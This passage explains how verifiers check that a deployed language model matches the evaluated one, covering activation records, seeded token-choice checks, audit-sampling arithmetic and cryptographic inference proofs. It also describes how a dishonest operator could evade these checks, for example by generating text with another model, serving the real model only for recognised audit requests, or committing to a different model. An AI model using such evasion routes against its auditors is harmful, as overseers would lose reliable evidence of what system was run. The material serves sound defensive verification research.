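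In *TOPLOC* (Ong and colleagues, 2025), the server also records the 128 largest values from the model's last hidden layer, encoding them and their positions in 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. The verifier recomputes the values and checks that they are close enough to the recorded ones. Ong and colleagues report that this detected changes to the model, prompt or numerical precision with 100% accuracy and no false positives.

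INTELLECT-2's developers used TOPLOC to check the answers that outside contributors generated for training. Jaghouar and colleagues say that checking could be up to 100 times faster than generating the answers. The trainers could also check a random selection of batches, since contributors didn't know in advance which ones would be checked.

Karvonen and colleagues found that TOPLOC's standard threshold, which is the same for every model, missed small changes such as quantisation. But a classifier they trained on the same kind of record detected 4-bit quantisation within a few tokens, so the weakness seems to be the threshold rather than the recorded values.

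More seriously, the record doesn't show how the server chose the text. An operator could generate an answer with another model, run the evaluated model over it and record genuine internal values. This would let the operator give answers that the evaluated model would refuse to give, but it wouldn't save computation, because it still requires a full pass through the evaluated model.

### Fixing the random choices

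Karvonen and colleagues' main method, Token-DiFR, checks the choice of each token. Many serving programs choose a token by adding random noise to every candidate's logit (the score from which the model calculates its probability) and taking the highest total:

total = logit + temperature × noise.

A random seed determines the noise, so a verifier with the same seed can reproduce it. Suppose the temperature is 1, "rises" has a logit of 2.0 and noise of 0.3, and "falls" has a logit of 1.9 and noise of 0.5. The totals are 2.3 and 2.4, so the server should choose "falls". Rounding could explain a choice of "rises", whose total is only 0.1 lower, but it is very unlikely to explain a choice of "sinks", whose total of −0.8 is 3.2 lower.

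The verifier caps each gap at a maximum value, averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the average with a threshold. It sets the threshold by first measuring gaps on trusted hardware, possibly with several acceptable GPU types and serving set-ups. On honest servers, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly.

The tests covered three models, with about a million tokens for each configuration. With false alarms limited to 1%, Token-DiFR distinguished 4-bit models from the originals almost perfectly after about 300 tokens. Detecting an 8-bit KV cache typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

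Small changes are harder to detect when a test has to accept more hardware and software setups as honest. For one Qwen model, switching to another serving program caused differences about as large as those from storing the KV cache in eight bits. The researchers judged these too large to count as harmless noise and excluded that program from their main comparison. Even without it, a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 was hard to detect when the honest servers used different GPUs. When the hardware and software matched, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the change.

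Karvonen and colleagues also propose Activation-DiFR, which records a few random combinations of the model's internal values. It detected 4-bit quantisation from two tokens and used 25–75% less data than earlier methods. Like TOPLOC, it doesn't check how the server chose the tokens.

Rerunning answers should quickly catch a swapped model or one quantized to 4 bits. It would catch a few changed weights only if their effects exceeded the allowance for rounding. A defective chip might produce one token with an enormous gap between the original output and the rerun, but averaging over thousands of tokens could hide it. In one study, scores that gave more weight to rare, large gaps were better at finding a simulated bug that affected 1% of tokens. The verifier would still have to rerun an affected answer to find the bug.

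### How many answers to check

Rerunning every answer would add a lot of computation, so verifiers usually check a random share s. Each of k bad answers escapes with probability 1 − s, so the chance of checking at least one is

1 − (1 − s)<sup>k</sup>.

With s = 1%, this reaches 95% when k is about 300, because 0.99<sup>300</sup> is about 0.05. The result doesn't depend on the total number of answers. If an operator sends 1% of requests to another model, 300 bad answers accumulate after about 30,000 requests, which a popular service could receive in minutes.

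A chip that rarely fails is much harder to catch this way. If Google's median defective accelerator produces one bad answer every 1,100 hours, it would take almost 38 years to produce 300. The formula also holds only if the check detects every bad answer it examines. If it detects only half, k has to be about 600.

The operator must not know which answers the verifier will check until after sending them. Otherwise, the operator could use the evaluated model only for those answers. Users of open models can already run a simple check by asking for the most probable token every time, which requires no shared seed. But a dishonest provider could recognise these requests and use the correct model only for them.

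Random audits also offer little protection against a single targeted substitution. An operator who swaps the model for one request has a 99% chance of avoiding detection by a random audit of 1% of requests.

### Proving an answer without revealing the weights

A cryptographic proof lets a verifier check a computation without repeating it. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short value that, like a hash, binds it to one set of weights. For each answer, the provider produces a proof that running the model with those weights on the prompt gives that answer.

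These proofs commonly turn each matrix into a formula that also has values between and beyond its rows and columns. In the earlier checksum example, A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and their product C has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). If u is the row number and v the column number, both counted from 0, the formula for C is

C(u, v) = (1 − u)(1 − v) × 19 + (1 − u)v × 22 + u(1 − v) × 43 + uv × 50.

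It gives the four original entries when u and v are 0 or 1, and C(2, 3) = 100. The same construction for A and B gives

A(2, 0) × B(0, 3) + A(2, 1) × B(1, 3) = 5 × 8 + 6 × 10 = 100.

The two results agree because the multiplication was correct. If somebody changed the 22 to 30, C(2, 3) would be 76. Real systems do this arithmetic with remainders after division by a prime and choose the points at random from a very large set, so a wrong product almost never passes. Another procedure, sumcheck, lets the verifier check such a sum without adding up all its terms.

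Proofs of this kind have become much faster. In 2025, Karvonen and colleagues cited a system that took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights, and judged the approach impractical. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved 4,096 tokens from a model with 32 billion weights in 92.5 seconds on one GPU. The proof took 41 to 50 times as long as computing the tokens and would cost about 6.4 cents at public GPU prices.

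Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which keeps the weights secret. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times. Solberg describes FlashProve's use on Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model that has about 400 billion weights and uses about 16 billion of them for each token.

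*VRMaaS* (Liao, Xi and colleagues, 2026) proves the output of reward models, which score other models' answers and are often used in training. Each output is a single number rather than text.

| System | Model | Text covered | Proving time | Weights secret? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | No |
| Sable | Qwen3 mixture of experts, 30 billion | 4,096 tokens | 84.7 seconds | No |
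| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | 1,024 tokens | About 9 seconds each, in batches of 24 | Yes |
| VRMaaS | Reward model, 1 billion | 256 tokens | 49.8 seconds | Auditors see some values derived from them |
| VRMaaS | Reward model, 8 billion | 512 tokens | 206.1 seconds | Auditors see some values derived from them |

Checking a proof takes much less work. An auditor needs 1.94 to 5.11 seconds to check a VRMaaS proof, and about 19 seconds on one processor core to check a 4,096-token Sable proof of the 32-billion-weight model.

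A Sable proof covers every token of the answer, as well as the random choices and the stopping rule, while a FlashProve proof by default covers only the single most probable next token after a given text. An optional FlashProve setting covers every token of a reply, but its test is looser than checking that each token was the most probable.

A proof also has to identify the request. Liao and colleagues built a simple version that proved only the computation, and its proofs still passed after they changed the request, the model commitment or other surrounding details. Their full system rejected all these changes.

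### The model in the proof and the model in use

All three systems generate proofs for a version of the model that uses whole numbers, because ordinary floating-point results depend on the order of operations. This version can behave differently from the original. On a standard set of texts, Sable's version of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model had the same most probable token as the bfloat16 original at 86.3% of positions. In VRMaaS, the two versions preferred the same answer in 93.5–99% of comparisons.

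If a provider serves the whole-number version, evaluators should test that version, as with any other quantised model. If the provider serves the original, even an honest provider's answers will sometimes fail to match the proof. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) therefore tries to prove the floating-point computation that the server actually ran. The server records its intermediate results, and the proof checks a random sample of steps, allowing for rounding in each one.

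At its default settings, this design lets an operator skip just under half of the computation in every answer and still pass. Lowering the limit from 50% to 10% raises the number of sampled steps from 315 to 2,073 and multiplies the proving work by about 6.6. Song's most recent prototype took 450 seconds to produce a proof for a model with only 0.6 billion weights.

*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) also proves only part of the work, for models with up to 70 billion weights. It divides the computation into 163 chunks and proves five of them: two fixed chunks and three chosen at random from the other 161. A swapped model would make nearly every chunk wrong, so a single proof should catch it. If only one of those 161 chunks is wrong, the chance of checking it is 3/161, or about 1.9%. An error that recurred in one such chunk of every answer would take about 160 proofs to catch with 95% probability.

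A complete proof like Sable's is far stricter. If the commitment matches the evaluated weights, the operator can't produce a valid proof for an answer from a different model, a further quantised copy or a copy with a few changed weights, unless the evaluated model would have given the same answer. The operator also couldn't prove an answer in which a defective chip had changed a token. An error that left every token unchanged would pass, but it wouldn't have harmed the user.

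Because proofs take so much computation, an operator might prove only a random sample of answers. Proving 1% of answers with Sable would add roughly 40–50% to the computation for serving. The audit formula also applies to this sample, so a rarely failing chip could go undetected for decades even if each proof is exact.

### Who can check a secret model

Anyone with suitable hardware can rerun an open model, but a verifier needs the developer's weights, and usually the users' prompts, to rerun a closed one.

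The developer can do this itself on separate, well-tested machines. That would help an honest company find accidental faults but wouldn't convince a suspicious outsider. An independent auditor could hold a copy of the weights instead, but each extra copy increases the risk of theft. The auditor would also need the provider's method of choosing tokens, including its random seeds.

*IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes audits in which the weights stay with the provider. The provider publishes a hash of the secret model and records the logits used to choose each token and expert. This takes about one kilobyte per token for the largest open models. Users receive a commitment to this record with each answer, so the provider can't alter the record later. For randomly selected requests, the provider has to supply evidence that the computation was correct.

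Full cryptographic proofs go further because any user can check them, but not every proof system keeps the weights secret. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 Sable proofs would leak a closed model's weights, so Sable currently suits only open models. FlashProve is designed to hide the weights, but Solberg reports that one commitment can serve at most 688,127 batches.

Users also need to know that the commitment refers to the evaluated model, because a provider could otherwise commit to a different model from the start and give every user a valid proof. Anyone can recompute Sable's commitment from an open model's published weights, but for a closed model, evaluators would have to confirm and publish the commitment, as they would a weight hash.
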